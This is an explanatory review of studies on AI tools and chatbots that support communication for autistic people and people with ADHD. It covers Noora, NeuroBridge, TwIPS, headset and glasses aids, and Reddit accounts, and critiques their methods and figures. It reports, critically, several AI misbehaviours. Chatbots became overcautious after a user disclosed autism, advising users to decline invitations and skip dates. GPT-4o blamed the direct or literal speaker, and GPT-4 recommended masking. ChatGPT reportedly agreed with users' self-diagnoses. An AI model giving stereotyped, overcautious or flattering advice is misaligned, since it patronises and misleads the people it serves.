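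Each exercise starts with a short statement on the screen, such as "My current job is too stressful", which the software also reads aloud. The user clicks a button to judge the statement positive, neutral or negative, and finds out at once whether that was right. Then the user types or speaks a reply. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, grades the reply and explains the grade. If the user says sorry and asks whether there is anyone the speaker could talk to, the reply passes and confetti appears. If the user replies "Well mine isn't", the reply fails, and the software explains that it could sound uncaring and suggests a better one.

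In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Empathetic Statements in Autistic Adolescents and Adults*, Koegel, Ponder and colleagues describe preparing about 330 statements in advance. A language model helped write some of them, and members of the Stanford University team checked them all. The team also wrote the example replies, so GPT-4 produces only the grades and explanations during a session. This limits the risk of bizarre or harmful content and makes it harder for a lonely user to treat Noora as a friend. But each exercise ends after one reply, so Noora gives no practice in continuing the conversation, such as listening to the answer and responding to it.

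Noora shows users an example reply only after they have tried and failed. If a tool suggested the words first, users would not practise coming up with a reply themselves.

Noora's grading is fairly accurate. Two human raters checked 300 grades and agreed with 85% of them. In one disagreement, a user had answered a remark about stress with "Sorry to hear that. Me too." The raters accepted this, but Noora marked it wrong for turning attention to the user. The raters found 95% of the explanations satisfactory and none offensive.

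### The randomised trial

Koegel and colleagues tested Noora with 30 autistic people aged 11 to 35. All of them could hold a 20-minute conversation, but in a first test they had replied with empathy to no more than 60% of emotional remarks. Half used Noora for about four weeks, and the other half were a waitlist control group. The target was ten exercises a day, five days a week, or 200 in total. Most Noora users exceeded this, but one did only 55.

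Before and after the four weeks, each participant talked by video for about 20 minutes with a specialist in autism, without help from Noora. The specialist worked at least five emotional remarks into the conversation, three about something bad, such as a headache, and two about something good. "Oh no!" or "Bummer" counted as an empathetic reply to a bad day, but "Uh huh", silence or a change of subject did not.

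| | Noora group | Waitlist group |
|---|---|---|
| Empathetic replies before | 16.67% | 28.87% |
| Empathetic replies after | 50.94% | 31.40% |
| Average gain, as reported | 37.67 points | 2.53 points |

The Noora group's rate of empathetic replies tripled, while the waitlist group's barely changed. In a conversation with five emotional remarks, the Noora group's empathetic replies would rise from about one to two or three.

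Stanford HAI's *An AI Social Coach Is Teaching Empathy to People with Autism* (2025) gives the average increase as 38 percent, which is the table's 37.67 percentage points, rounded. But the average rose from 16.67 to 50.94, an increase of only 34.27 points. Both averages cover the same 15 people, so the average gain must equal the difference between them, and at least one of the published numbers appears to be wrong. The error makes little practical difference, because by either figure the Noora group gained over 30 points more than the waitlist group.

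The improvement came from more than one or two people. The statistical test compares each Noora user's gain with each waitlist member's gain, for 225 pairs (15 × 15). The reported result (U = 35) means that the Noora user gained more in about 190 of those pairs, or 84%, counting ties as half. Still, about a third of the Noora group made only small gains.

Scores within the app rose much less. Of the 14 people who did enough exercises to compare, ten scored higher on their last 50 replies than on their first 50, by an average of 13 percentage points. One participant went from 20% to 100% in conversation but had already scored 88% in the first 50 exercises. Participants judged the tone of Noora's statements correctly 93% of the time on average. So at least some of them could already recognise a feeling and write a suitable reply when the task was obvious. Practice may have taught them to notice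 when a remark in ordinary conversation calls for such a reply, and it may also have taught them what the researchers were listening for.

### How much the trial can show

A technical fault weakened the randomisation. The first ten people assigned to Noora saw some statements that did not call for empathy, so the researchers removed these participants and recruited ten others. Koegel and colleagues describe matching the replacements with people in the waitlist control group, but they do not mention a new coin toss. Only a third of the final Noora group may therefore have been assigned at random. The Noora group also started 12 points lower than the waitlist group, which gave it more room to improve.

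As with any waitlist comparison, some of the gain may have come from attention, expectation or thinking about conversation every day. Role play with a friend or a therapist might have worked as well. The trial also cannot show which part of Noora mattered. In a Stanford trial with about 90 novice counsellors, practice helped only when it came with feedback. This evidence is indirect, because trainee counsellors differ from autistic teenagers in many ways, but it suggests that a chatbot that plays a neighbour without giving feedback might achieve little.

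The final conversations were a stricter test than most studies of social training programs use, and in 28 of the 30 the specialist did not know which group the participant was in. But the specialist's remarks closely resembled the ones in the exercises, and real bad news is often harder to recognise. Real conversations can also continue after the first reply. When the man outside the shop hears "We got the results. It isn't good," replying "Oh no, I'm so sorry" would earn him full marks, but the neighbour may go on talking for ten minutes.

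The researchers held the last test conversation at the end of the four weeks, so nobody knows how long the gain lasts. They did not measure friendships or employment. Koegel is a partner in an autism consultancy and edits the journal that published the trial, though she took no part in its decision on the paper.

### Three interns in a hospital

A second Noora study took place at work. *Stanford scientists’ AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication, studies show* (Dolan, 2026) describes three autistic interns aged 19 to 22 who practised with Noora before or after their hospital shifts, three days a week. Their job coaches occasionally started a brief chat, in person or by phone, mentioned something like a mistake at work or feeling overwhelmed, and recorded how the interns replied.

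The first intern replied with empathy about half the time before training, and his scores ranged from 75% to 100% afterwards. The second intern's scores rose from an average of 29% to a consistently high level. The third had mostly given short, literal replies. He improved markedly once he could dictate his answers to Noora, and eventually reached 90%.

With only three interns, the researchers could not usefully compare two groups. Instead they started each intern's training at a different time, which is called a multiple baseline design. As with the early memory books, if each person improves just when their own training starts, the training is the likely cause. An outside event, such as the arrival of a friendly new supervisor, could explain that pattern only if something similar happened to each intern just as their training started.

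The third intern fits the pattern less well, because his main improvement came after the switch to dictation. The coaches also made the remarks and recorded the replies, and they probably knew who had started training. Even so, unlike the larger trial, the study tested interns talking to people they knew in a place where the skill mattered.

### Chatbots for ADHD and other programs for autism

Most trials of AI training in neurodivergent people have measured something other than conversation. Mitsea, Drigas and Skianis (2026), in *AI-Driven Interventions for Neurocognitive, Self-Regulation, and Adaptive Skill Development*, reviewed 24 randomised trials, including the Noora trial. ADHD was the condition that researchers had studied most. Several of the trials tested chatbots or voice assistants:

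| People with ADHD | What the AI did | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | Gave therapy exercises and information about ADHD for four weeks | Less impulsivity |
| Adults | Supported education about ADHD for three weeks | Less inattention, as in a group with a conventional app |
| Children | Guided them through daily routines by voice | Less inattention and more confidence in managing their own behaviour |
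| Children | Read stories with them and discussed the stories | Better emotional control and more cooperation with parents |
| Kindergarten children | Led shared reading | More gains in spoken vocabulary than when parents led the reading |

Going by the review's descriptions, none of these trials assessed a conversation with another person. The closest one found more cooperative behaviour between children and parents. The trial that found adults became less impulsive reported symptoms and did not record anyone talking, though less impulsive adults may also interrupt less. So there is no good evidence yet on whether practising with a chatbot helps people with ADHD take turns or stay on topic.

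Mitsea and colleagues count the Noora trial as evidence of better emotional regulation. This is misleading, because the trial measured how participants replied to other people's feelings, not how they regulated their own.

Kuca, Stencel and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported therapeutic interventions for autism spectrum disorder*, found 14 studies, mostly of robots, virtual reality and wearable devices. They did not include Noora, and they report that none of the participants were adults. *Application of Artificial Intelligence Tools for Social and Psychological Enhancement of Students* is a narrower review of five studies, of which four used humanoid robots and one used a robotic dog.

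A few of the studies in Kuca and colleagues' review did measure how participants dealt with people. In a small randomised trial, autistic teenagers spent about ten hours practising job interviews with a virtual interviewer, and then performed better in mock interviews than a control group. In another, children wore smart glasses that identified facial expressions. Their scores for everyday social behaviour rose by 4.6 points, compared with 1.1 in the control group, but they did no better than the control group on tests of recognising emotions. In a study with no control group, 12 children played games with a robot at home every day for a month, and afterwards were better at sharing attention with an adult when the robot was absent.

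These results make it more plausible that skills learned with a machine can carry over to interactions with people. But Kuca and colleagues found very little data on whether such skills last for months or years in ordinary life, and there is also very little for Noora.

### The double empathy objection

Noora's grading is based on the assumption that some ways of responding to bad news are right and others wrong. It would give no credit to a man who says nothing when he hears bad news about his neighbour's scan but brings soup the next day.

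The double empathy problem attributes difficulties in conversation to both sides, whereas the traditional view attributes them to a social deficit in autistic people. Haroon, Toumanios and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroBridge*, note that many autistic people, though not all, prefer direct and literal language. If someone asks, "Can you open the window?", an autistic listener may say "Yes" and stay seated. The speaker may think this is rude, but the listener answered the question, and either of them could have prevented the misunderstanding.

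*NeuroWise* (Tang, Mo and colleagues, 2026) summarises some of the evidence for this view. Non-autistic people often misjudge what autistic people mean, and conversations between two autistic people tend to go more smoothly than mixed ones. If the difficulty lay entirely in autistic people, conversations between two of them should go worse. This makes it hard to blame one side for misunderstandings between the two groups, though it doesn't mean that every autistic person talks easily with every other, or that none of them wants help.

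If both sides contribute to the problem, training only autistic people makes them do all the adapting. Haroon and colleagues argue that this makes conversation inauthentic and exhausting for them, and at worst it teaches them to mask. Results are also hard to interpret when a test counts only conventional replies, because a higher score could mean that two people understand each other better or that one has learned to imitate the other.

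*Noora*, a post on the autistic-led blog Autism Answers Back, applies this objection to the trial. The writer points out that the research team wrote the model answers, and thinks they reflect mainstream American conversation. The trial did not measure whether conversations felt better to the autistic participants, whether their partners understood them better, or whether they became less lonely. The writer also objects to Stanford's headline about teaching empathy to people with autism, because it implies that they lack it. The trial's data support that complaint, since participants nearly always recognised whether a statement was positive or negative, and were learning a particular way to express empathy.

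The post suggests a different version of Noora, in which autistic people write the model answers, users choose which style to practise, and non-autistic people learn to recognise autistic forms of empathy.

Koegel and colleagues anticipated much of this criticism. They accept that many autistic people are comfortable with how they communicate and would rather have accommodation than training. But they report that 51 of 53 people said they wanted to improve their socialising, and the trial admitted only those who had substantial difficulty in the first conversation. Twenty autistic people tried Noora before the trial and suggested changes, including the confetti. Noora accepts many different replies. Many participants asked to keep using it.

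This is a good answer to the criticism that the researchers forced training on people who did not want it. Someone about to start a job may reasonably want to know what colleagues expect, whoever is to blame for the misunderstandings. But people can want a better social life without agreeing that "Bummer" is a better reply than "Uh huh". People who volunteer for such a trial are also more likely than others to want this kind of help.

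Eleven of the 15 Noora users in the trial said they could use the skills regularly and that the skills suited their conversations, while two disagreed. The number who felt very confident about responding to other people's good or bad fortune rose from two to four. These answers give little evidence of whether the conversations themselves improved. A future trial could measure this by asking both people after an ordinary conversation how well they understood each other and whether they would like to talk again.

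### Training the non-autistic partner

Haroon and colleagues built NeuroBridge to teach non-autistic people how to communicate with autistic people. The user chooses a topic and chats by text with an AI character who is direct and literal. After writing a message, the user sees three versions of it and picks the one they think would be clearest to the character. For example, "Is there a way to speed this up?" could be a yes-or-no question or a request for advice, so the character asks which the user means. The user then sees an explanation and a clearer wording. Other exercises cover figures of speech, ambiguous emojis, and direct remarks that a non-autistic person might take as rude.

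Three autistic students advised on the design. They recommended, for example, that the character ask about an unclear message instead of guessing, because that is what they would do. The researchers also did not mention autism in their instructions to the language model, so that it would not draw on stereotypes.

Twelve non-autistic people aged 18 to 34 tried NeuroBridge for about 90 minutes. Many were surprised by how an autistic person might read their messages. When a similar problem came up again, most could pick the clearest wording. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave an average of 5.8 to the statement that the simulation had helped them recognise differences in communication, and 5.6 to the statement that it would influence how they talked to autistic people. But they completed the survey only afterwards, so we cannot tell from it how much their views had changed.

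Some participants came away with stereotypes. One thought the character's comprehension was slightly below average because it took common metaphors literally. Another warned that users might mistake a difference for a lack of intelligence. Most accepted the portrayal of autism as accurate, including some who knew too little about autism to judge. Participants also agreed, with an average rating of 5.3, that social skills training can benefit autistic people, which suggests they did not see the two approaches as competing.

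Like Noora, NeuroBridge is for use before a conversation. In Disability Insider (2026), Haroon contrasts it with a translator that a traveller consults on the spot, and says it is more useful for learning about autistic communication and adjusting one's own.

NeuroWise, developed by Tang and colleagues, has had a more rigorous test. They randomly assigned 30 non-autistic adults to one of two versions of a text conversation with Alex, a simulated autistic partner who expects pizza every Friday. In both versions, the participant has come home with strong-smelling Thai food instead. Half of the participants only chatted with Alex. The other half also saw a bar showing Alex's stress level and, when it rose sharply, an explanation of what Alex might be feeling and advice on how to respond.

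Before and after the simulation, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that most communication problems would go away if autistic people followed typical social rules, and that people with good intentions need not change how they communicate. Average agreement fell by 0.63 points in the group with coaching and rose by 0.30 in the group without it. The difference between the groups' changes was statistically significant (p = 0.02). The rise in the group without coaching was small and could be due to chance, but it is a reason to be careful with simulations that give no explanation, because a frustrating conversation with an artificial autistic person might leave some users more inclined to blame autistic people.

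The coached group also finished in a median of 8 turns, compared with 11. Tang and colleagues report this as 37% fewer, but 8 is 27% fewer than 11. Alex's final stress level did not differ between the groups. A shorter conversation may be better when someone is upset about dinner, but not in every case.

Two human raters largely agreed with the software's estimates of stress in scripted conversations, but their agreement does not show that a real autistic person would feel as stressed as the software estimated. Tang and colleagues say that future versions need autistic collaborators. Neither they nor Haroon and colleagues arranged for participants to talk to an autistic person afterwards, so the tools for non-autistic people have not passed even the limited test that Noora passed.

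## Studies of AI help while an autistic person is communicating

Noora's users practise with a chatbot and then have real conversations without its help. Other tools help during the conversation by explaining a message, suggesting wording or advising the user what to do next. A good result with such a tool shows only how well the user communicates while using it. Most of these tools work on text, where a user can take a minute to reply without the other person noticing.

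### A browser tool for checking messages

Algahtani (2026), in *Using natural language processing to support digital communication in adolescents*, tested a browser extension with 16 autistic people aged 15 to 28. They wrote messages as usual for two weeks, had the tool for eight weeks, and then had a two-week follow-up. The extension estimated the tone and purpose of each message and how hard it was to read. It offered a suggestion if the tone was unusual for that user, if the text was above a ninth-grade reading level (about age 14 or 15), or if its estimate of the tone or purpose was uncertain. Nothing changed unless the user clicked to accept. The language models were small enough to run on the user's computer, so no message went to an outside company, but the models were far weaker than current ones.

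Participants used the tool as much or as little as they liked in their everyday messages. Each week they also worked through set situations, such as a formal email, a group chat or an emotional disagreement, with a non-autistic partner. Two raters scored how clearly the participants wrote in these situations.

| | Before | With the tool | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of messages (out of 5) | 3.12 | 3.89 | 3.71 |
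| Appropriateness of messages (out of 5) | 3.04 | 3.76 | 3.58 |
| Anxiety about communicating (out of 7) | 4.8 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Confidence in communicating (out of 10) | 4.2 | 6.8 | 6.3 |

At follow-up, clarity was still 0.59 points above where it had started, about three-quarters of the original gain. Algahtani does not state whether participants still had the tool at that point, so it is unclear what this result means for dependence. The article discusses how well skills last, which suggests that they no longer had it. But participants also rated its usability again at follow-up, which would make more sense if they did.

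If the tool was off, 3.71 is an unaided score, which means that after eight weeks of help participants were writing more clearly on their own than they had before the study. If it was on, 3.71 is another aided score, and the study did not measure dependence.

Even if the results are read favourably, the tool may not have caused the improvement. The study had no control group, and by the follow-up participants had spent two months on similar exercises with the same partner. That practice alone could help someone communicate more clearly and feel less anxious. Algahtani also developed the scales for clarity, anxiety and confidence for this study, and nobody had checked them against established measures. The raters may have been able to guess from a message whether its writer had the tool.

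Some of the figures are inconsistent. Algahtani gives the rise in confidence as 42%, but a rise from 4.2 to 6.8 is 62%. The 42% may be an average of the rises in four areas of confidence, which were 52%, 48%, 38% and 29%. But if those four areas made up the whole scale, the total could not have risen by 62%, because none of them rose by more than 52%. Algahtani also reports an effect size for clarity of 0.74 standard deviations, but the gain of 0.77 points divided by the spread of the scores, about 0.55, is 1.4.

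A more important uncertainty is whether this study includes any ratings from conversation partners. The rise from 3.04 to 3.76 appears in one place as the appropriateness of messages and in another as partners' own ratings of how well they understood the messages. Partner ratings would be valuable because most studies of these tools leave the other person out.

The interviews are easier to interpret. One participant began to notice problems with tone "even when the tool wasn't active", and another could predict what it would suggest. Both accounts sound like learning, but they don't establish it. Others said they used the tool selectively. One called it essential for writing to a professor but turned it off when writing to a best friend. Someone who uses it this way still gets regular practice without it. Two of the 16 participants reported little benefit.

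### A preview of the other person's reaction

A person who asks a friend "does this sound okay?" before sending a message is looking for something slightly different, a forecast of how the reader will take it. Haroon and Dogar (2024), in *TwIPS*, describe a messaging app that offers one. Rukhshan Haroon later worked on NeuroBridge, the program that teaches non-autistic people about autistic communication. TwIPS uses GPT-4 for three features:

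- Interpret explains the tone and meaning of an incoming message, including its emojis and figures of speech.
- Preview describes how the recipient may feel on reading a draft, and holds back a message that seems blunt until the user presses send again.
- Suggest offers a softer version of a message that Preview has marked as blunt.

Eight autistic adults tried TwIPS in a laboratory session of about two hours. They first planned a birthday surprise with a character called Ben, whose lines the researchers had written. For each of his messages they had a ready-made reply, sometimes a deliberately blunt one, which they could send, change or replace with the app's alternative. They then planned a trip with a version of Ben run by GPT-4, which used sarcasm and jokes to give them something to interpret.

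Seven of the eight participants wanted to keep using all three features. On a scale from 1 to 7, Interpret scored highest for continued use (6.25), followed by Preview (5.88) and Suggest (5.13). One exchange shows why Suggest scored lowest. A participant's draft asked whether inviting other people was really necessary, and the app replaced it with an open question about whether to keep the party small or invite everyone. The new version was more polite, but Ben could no longer tell from it that the writer wanted a small party. The participant thought that someone who accepted every suggestion would become passive and probably unhappier as a result.

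Preview had a related fault. It warned one participant that Ben might find a message dismissive of large groups, and the participant replied that this was exactly the point. The warning described the tone correctly, but the participant had meant it that way, and an app cannot tell from the wording alone whether bluntness is intentional.

Participants agreed strongly (6.63 out of 7) that Preview could prevent misunderstandings. But Ben was not a person, so he had no reactions to compare with Preview's predictions. To test whether the predictions are accurate, researchers would have to show the same messages to real recipients and ask how they felt.

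Several participants thought the explanations would teach them something. One said Preview helped her understand what other people find rude, so she could recognise it next time. The same participant worried about trusting Interpret when it was wrong, and wanted it to show how likely it was to be right. Haroon and Dogar suggest that the app could give less help as a user gains experience. They did not test whether anyone wrote differently without the app.

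A language model may also not be a neutral judge of tone. Haroon, Haroon and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Normative Bias in AI-mediated Cross-neurotype Communication*, gave GPT-4o 300 two-line dialogues in which one speaker was direct or literal. In one, a speaker says that somebody's words cut like a knife, and the other asks whether anyone is bleeding. An advisory board of autistic people checked and revised the dialogues. When the researchers asked who needed to communicate better, GPT-4o consistently picked the direct or literal speaker and rarely the other one. When the prompt mentioned autism or neurodiversity, it answered more often that neither needed to improve, but it still criticised the autistic style in many cases.

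An app built on such a model would tend to leave the autistic user to repair every misunderstanding with a non-autistic person. The double empathy view implies that half of the warnings should go to the other person. One TwIPS participant proposed an app that rewrites non-autistic people's messages in direct language.

### Advice about problems at work

Many difficult exchanges take more than one message, such as when a worker asks a supervisor for clearer instructions or goes back to a colleague after an argument. Autistic people already bring such problems to chatbots. For *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,984 posts from users who described what they do with ChatGPT.

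Jang, Moharana and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (*It's the only thing I can trust*, 2024) asked 11 autistic workers to put their own questions about workplace communication to two chatbots. "Paprika" was GPT-4, and "Pepper" was a graduate student with three years of work experience who had first taken advice from a specialist on supporting neurodivergent colleagues. Participants believed both were software, so they could criticise either without fear of hurting someone. They talked to each twice, for up to ten minutes at a time.

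Nine of the 11 participants preferred GPT-4 to the student. On average, they rated GPT-4's usefulness 5.8 out of 7 and the student's 4.2. For how well each understood them, they gave GPT-4 6.1 and the student 4.8. GPT-4 answered the first six participants a little faster and at greater length than the student did. For the other five, the researchers slowed GPT-4 down and kept its answers close to the student's in length, and these participants preferred it by an even wider margin.

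Much of what they liked had little to do with the advice, such as numbered lists, quick answers, privacy and a polite tone. Seven were annoyed that the student often asked questions before answering. GPT-4 tended to answer at once, based on assumptions about the circumstances. Most participants felt understood as a result, but four worried about the assumptions. A good adviser may need to ask questions first, so a preference for the faster answer is weak evidence that it was better.

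The researchers also asked a counsellor who runs a job-training programme for autistic students to read the conversations. She often found GPT-4's advice close to her own, and praised its suggestion that a worker keep a written record of a dispute with a supervisor. But she objected that "be approachable" is little use to someone who does not know what approachable behaviour looks like. She also objected that advice on asking a supervisor for accommodations assumed the supervisor would agree, which could leave the worker not knowing what to do if the supervisor refused. When GPT-4 told a veterinary assistant always to put the patient first, she thought it might push the assistant to overwork.

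I̶t̶ would be too simple to conclude that the expert was right and the users were wrong.

The participants were comparing GPT-4 with the help they had. Five said they had nobody to rely on for advice about communication at work, and one had stopped asking her husband because his reactions hurt. The counsellor was comparing it with good professional coaching, which few of the participants could get. Nobody tried the advice at work during the study, so the results don't show whose judgement was more accurate.

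Only two participants told GPT-4 that they were autistic. Jang and colleagues report that GPT-4 still recommended masking, such as making eye contact and smiling, though less often. It also suggested that a worker disclose their autism, which can be risky in an unsympathetic workplace.

### Advice after a user discloses autism

In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) tested how telling a chatbot about an autism diagnosis changes its advice. They wrote a dilemma for each of 12 common stereotypes of autistic people, such as that they are introverted or uninterested in romance. In the introversion dilemma, a tired worker asks whether to join colleagues for drinks or politely decline. They then used language models to produce 120 variations of each dilemma.

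The researchers first checked that the dilemmas worked by adding a statement that the user had the stereotypical trait or its opposite. This changed the advice significantly in 64 of 72 combinations of model and stereotype. They then ran each dilemma with and without a statement such as "I am autistic". In total, they collected 345,000 responses from six models.

Disclosure significantly changed the advice in half of the 72 combinations. The largest effect was on social invitations. Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended declining 74.4% of the time when the user disclosed autism and 15.5% of the time when the user did not. Wohn and colleagues express such differences as a gap:

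gap = difference between the two rates / the larger rate

For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the gap is (74.4 − 15.5) / 74.4, or 0.79. The measure is relative, so a change from 1% to 5% would give the same gap as a change from 15% to 75%, although it would affect far fewer people.

| Decision | Direction of advice after disclosure | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to accept a social invitation | Decline | 0.79 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) |
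| Whether to try something new | Stay with a favourite | 0.73 (DeepSeek-V3) |
| Whether to go on a date | Stay at home | 0.40 (Llama 4 Scout) |
| Whether to confront someone | Let it go | 0.20 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) |

Disclosing autism significantly shifted the recommendations of at least five of the six models on each of these decisions. It made the models about 2.4 times as likely, on average, to recommend declining an invitation. It had little effect on their advice in dilemmas about honesty, meanness or low intelligence. Petrova (2026) reports in *Disclosing autism to AI chatbots prompts overly cautious, stereotypical advice* that one model advised against dating nearly 70% of the time after disclosure.

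Stereotypes explain only part of this. If a model simply treated autistic users as introverted, disclosing autism should change its advice most on the same dilemmas as disclosing introversion. That was partly true for invitations, but the link was weak for dating and confrontation. Wohn and colleagues suspect that the models also became more cautious in general, or gave the answer an autistic person would supposedly like to hear.

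One piece of cautious advice may do no harm, since the worker in the example is tired and an evening at home could be the right choice. The danger is in following such advice repeatedly. Someone who received one such invitation a week for a year and always did what Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended would go out about 44 times without disclosure and about 13 times with it. Colleagues who hear "no" three weeks out of four may also stop asking, and the user would lose both company and social practice. The yearly totals are arithmetic and the social effects are guesswork, since nobody has tracked how often users take such advice.

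The researchers showed examples to 11 autistic adults, who disagreed about them. One was furious that a model had discouraged a user from asking someone out, while another thought the same advice made some sense. One participant said such caution "keeps you safe" but means giving up being yourself.

Another participant welcomed it because she would rather not be pushed into something that led to burnout. Some participants approved of the advice in one situation and found it patronising in another.

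Explanations also changed participants' minds. One participant saw a chart of the recommendations and assumed that the model's reasoning was condescending, but reconsidered after reading its explanation about the autistic person's comfort. The participant may have been right to reconsider, but a user at home sees only the considerate explanation, not the chart showing that the same model would have recommended that someone else go.

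Most of the 11 participants would still disclose their autism when asking for advice. They suggested describing specific traits or needs instead of giving only the diagnosis, or asking the question with and without the diagnosis and comparing the answers. This comparison is a sensible check, but it is harder with an assistant that remembers earlier conversations. A user who once mentioned autism while asking about office lighting could get more cautious advice about a date months later without knowing why.

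The audit's limits probably affect the size of these numbers. The models had to choose one of two options, but a chatbot in ordinary use can discuss both or ask what the user wants. The dilemmas were artificial, and the disclosure was a single sentence. All six models are now old, so the results may not hold for current ones.

### Glasses and headsets in face-to-face conversation

Speech leaves far less time for help. Superpower Glass, an early attempt, ran on Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera and a small display. According to Physician's Weekly, the software identified eight facial expressions for the wearer, including happiness, fear and contempt. Children could wear the glasses during ordinary play or use them in games where they and a parent acted out and guessed emotions.

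Medical Xpress' *Digital intervention ups socialization in children with autism* (2019) describes a randomised trial with 71 autistic children aged 6 to 12. All of them received standard behavioural therapy, and 40 also used the glasses at home in 20-minute sessions, four times a week for six weeks. HCPLive's *Study Explores Efficacy of Wearable Tech for Children with ASD* reports that the glasses group gained 4.58 points more than the control group on a scale of everyday social behaviour (p = 0.005), but the gains listed for each group in Kuca and colleagues' review differ by only about 3.5 points. The children with the glasses also did better on other measures, but Psychiatric News (2019) notes that those differences were not statistically significant.

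The children wore the glasses for only 80 minutes a week, so the scale mostly reflects how they behaved without them. In that respect the trial is closer to the Noora trial than to a test of live help. It is encouraging that the benefit extended beyond the sessions, but the ratings came from parents who knew whether their child had the glasses. Naming an expression is also very different from helping an adult decide what to say.

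*Understood* (Zhang, Li and Li, 2025) describes a newer system that does suggest words. It is designed for adults with ADHD, though the researchers think it could be adapted for autistic people. The user wears a HoloLens 2, a bulky headset that displays text over their view of the real world, and glances down to open the panels. One panel shows keywords from what each person has said, and another suggests the next few words. A small symbol turns red when the user wanders off topic. The panels fade after five seconds, partly to discourage users from relying on them.

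Ten university students with ADHD each had two conversations of about seven minutes with a researcher, one with the headset and one without. Half used the headset first. The researcher gave them details to remember, encouraged them to explore several ideas, and then asked them to summarise everything.

| | With headset | Without headset |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pauses | 15.6 | 18.9 |
| Average length of a pause | 4.2 seconds | 6.2 seconds |
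| Number of times off topic | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Average time off topic | 34 seconds | 49 seconds |

The headset did not significantly reduce how often students paused or wandered off topic, but they resumed speaking or returned to the topic sooner. Multiplying the average number of pauses by their average length gives about 66 seconds of pauses with the headset and 117 without it. The same calculation for wandering gives more than half of the conversation off topic without the headset. That seems high, and may reflect a task that invited digression more than how these students normally talk.

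Suggestions took about two seconds to appear, which would be far too slow for an ordinary reply but is useful to someone who would otherwise be stuck for six. One student could not think of a favourite place until the headset suggested "City Park", which reminded them of a picnic years earlier. Another student already had a word in mind but was struggling to say it, and the unrelated suggestions made things worse.

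Some students used the suggestions frequently. A therapist who watched the recordings feared that people who used them constantly might stop thinking for themselves and lose communication skills. Her concern is reasonable, but the study neither supports nor refutes it, because students had only one short session with the headset and were not tested later without it. Researchers could test it by lending students the headset for a few months and then taking it away, as Wilson and colleagues did with the pager.

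None of these studies measured how conversations go in daily life. Algahtani's participants used the tool on everyday messages, but the raters scored only the set tasks. The students in the headset study talked to a researcher who knew what was being tested, and Zhang and colleagues did not report what that researcher thought of the conversations. The studies therefore don't show whether a friend would mind a two-second glance at a panel more than a four-second silence, or would notice either.

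## What neurodivergent users report about chatbots

Most of the tools described so far were prototypes that people used for a few hours or weeks. Since late 2022, neurodivergent people have used ordinary chatbots for help with conversation, and many have written about it online. Some describe months of use in friendships and jobs, which the experiments did not cover.

### Twenty uses in Reddit communities

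*Exploring Large Language Models Through a Neurodivergent Lens* (Carik, Ping and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 55,000 posts, comments and replies from 27 subreddits, which are discussion groups on the website Reddit. The researchers first identified 61 subreddits for people with neurodivergent conditions and collected discussions from November 2022 to January 2024 that contained terms such as "ChatGPT", "AI" or "chatbots". Only autism, ADHD, dyslexia and social anxiety had enough posts to analyse.

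Three researchers read 1,653 of these entries and coded what the writers did with chatbots. Their agreement was high (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce). They found 20 uses, four in each of five areas:

| Area | Uses | Autism entries | ADHD entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | Getting the tone of a message right, interpreting social situations, practising difficult conversations, translating between neurodivergent and other people | 35% | 7% |
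| Emotional well-being | Managing emotions, having a listener who does not judge, casual talk, friendship | 28% | 7% |
| Mental health | Adding to therapy, looking up information, self-acceptance, countering negative thoughts | 8% | 3% |
| Work and productivity | Setting priorities, summarising, organising thoughts, applying for jobs | 8% | 26% |
| Learning | Tutoring, help with reading and spelling, new skills, creative ideas | 7% | 12% |

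The published percentages fit samples of 300 entries each for autism and ADHD, and 100 each for the other two conditions. Carik and colleagues describe reading roughly 400 per condition and do not explain the difference. If the autism and ADHD samples had 300 entries each, 104 autism entries were about communication: 42 about tone, 38 about interpreting social situations, 12 about practice and 12 about translation. Only 20 ADHD entries were about communication, 19 of them about tone.

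Most of this help was with writing, or came before or after a conversation. One autistic user generated opening lines for stressful situations and treated them as a starting point, not a script. After being bullied, another asked ChatGPT to explain people's behaviour. A user with ADHD used a chatbot to refine replies during serious discussions with friends, to avoid misunderstandings.

Some users complained that the replies assumed a neurotypical (not neurodivergent) reader. One person with ADHD found ChatGPT's answers "very neurotypical" and had to reword requests many times to get something that matched their own thinking. By the same calculation, only about nine of the 600 autism and ADHD entries made this complaint, while about 20 described trouble writing a request that worked at all. The problem could still be common, because readers may not notice unstated assumptions in advice.

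Users shared workarounds. A popular prompt tells ChatGPT to act as a life coach and ask detailed questions, but one autistic user's mind went blank when questioned, so they wrote a different version. According to *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026), others put their preferences and condition into the chatbot's standing instructions. This could backfire, because in the audit by Wohn and colleagues, some models gave more cautious advice when told that the user was autistic. One of their interviewees noticed that the advice sometimes praised neurotypical users for being different but encouraged autistic users to fit in.

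### Benefits and harms in a larger set of posts

Ma and colleagues looked only at autism and ChatGPT, but over a longer period. They collected 6,013 posts from Reddit, X and Tumblr, dated January 2023 to September 2025. They used a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove about a third as irrelevant, leaving 3,984. Two researchers checked a sample of 162 posts and agreed almost completely on which concerned ChatGPT and autism. The lead author later removed posts about other people, such as an autistic husband, so fewer than 3,984 are first-person accounts.

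The lead author then gave passages short labels, called codes, and grouped them into four benefits and three harms:

| | Codes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit: translating messages | 86 | ChatGPT turned a worker's angry complaint about a colleague's vague answers into a calm request |
| Benefit: planning | 58 | Someone who could not get started listed every task and asked ChatGPT to prioritise them |
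| Benefit: affirming identity | 50 | A questionnaire from ChatGPT, based on diagnostic criteria, convinced someone that they were autistic |
| Benefit: calming down | 45 | Someone overwhelmed at a public pool typed a plea for help and found the reply useful |
| Harm: reinforcing delusions | 18 | A user warned others that ChatGPT would agree with their self-diagnosis |
| Harm: automated masking | 16 | Someone could no longer send an email without asking ChatGPT what to say |
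| Harm: conflict with a sense of justice | 16 | Someone gave up AI because of its social and environmental effects |

There were nearly five times as many codes for benefits as for harms, but the number of codes does not show how many users reported each.

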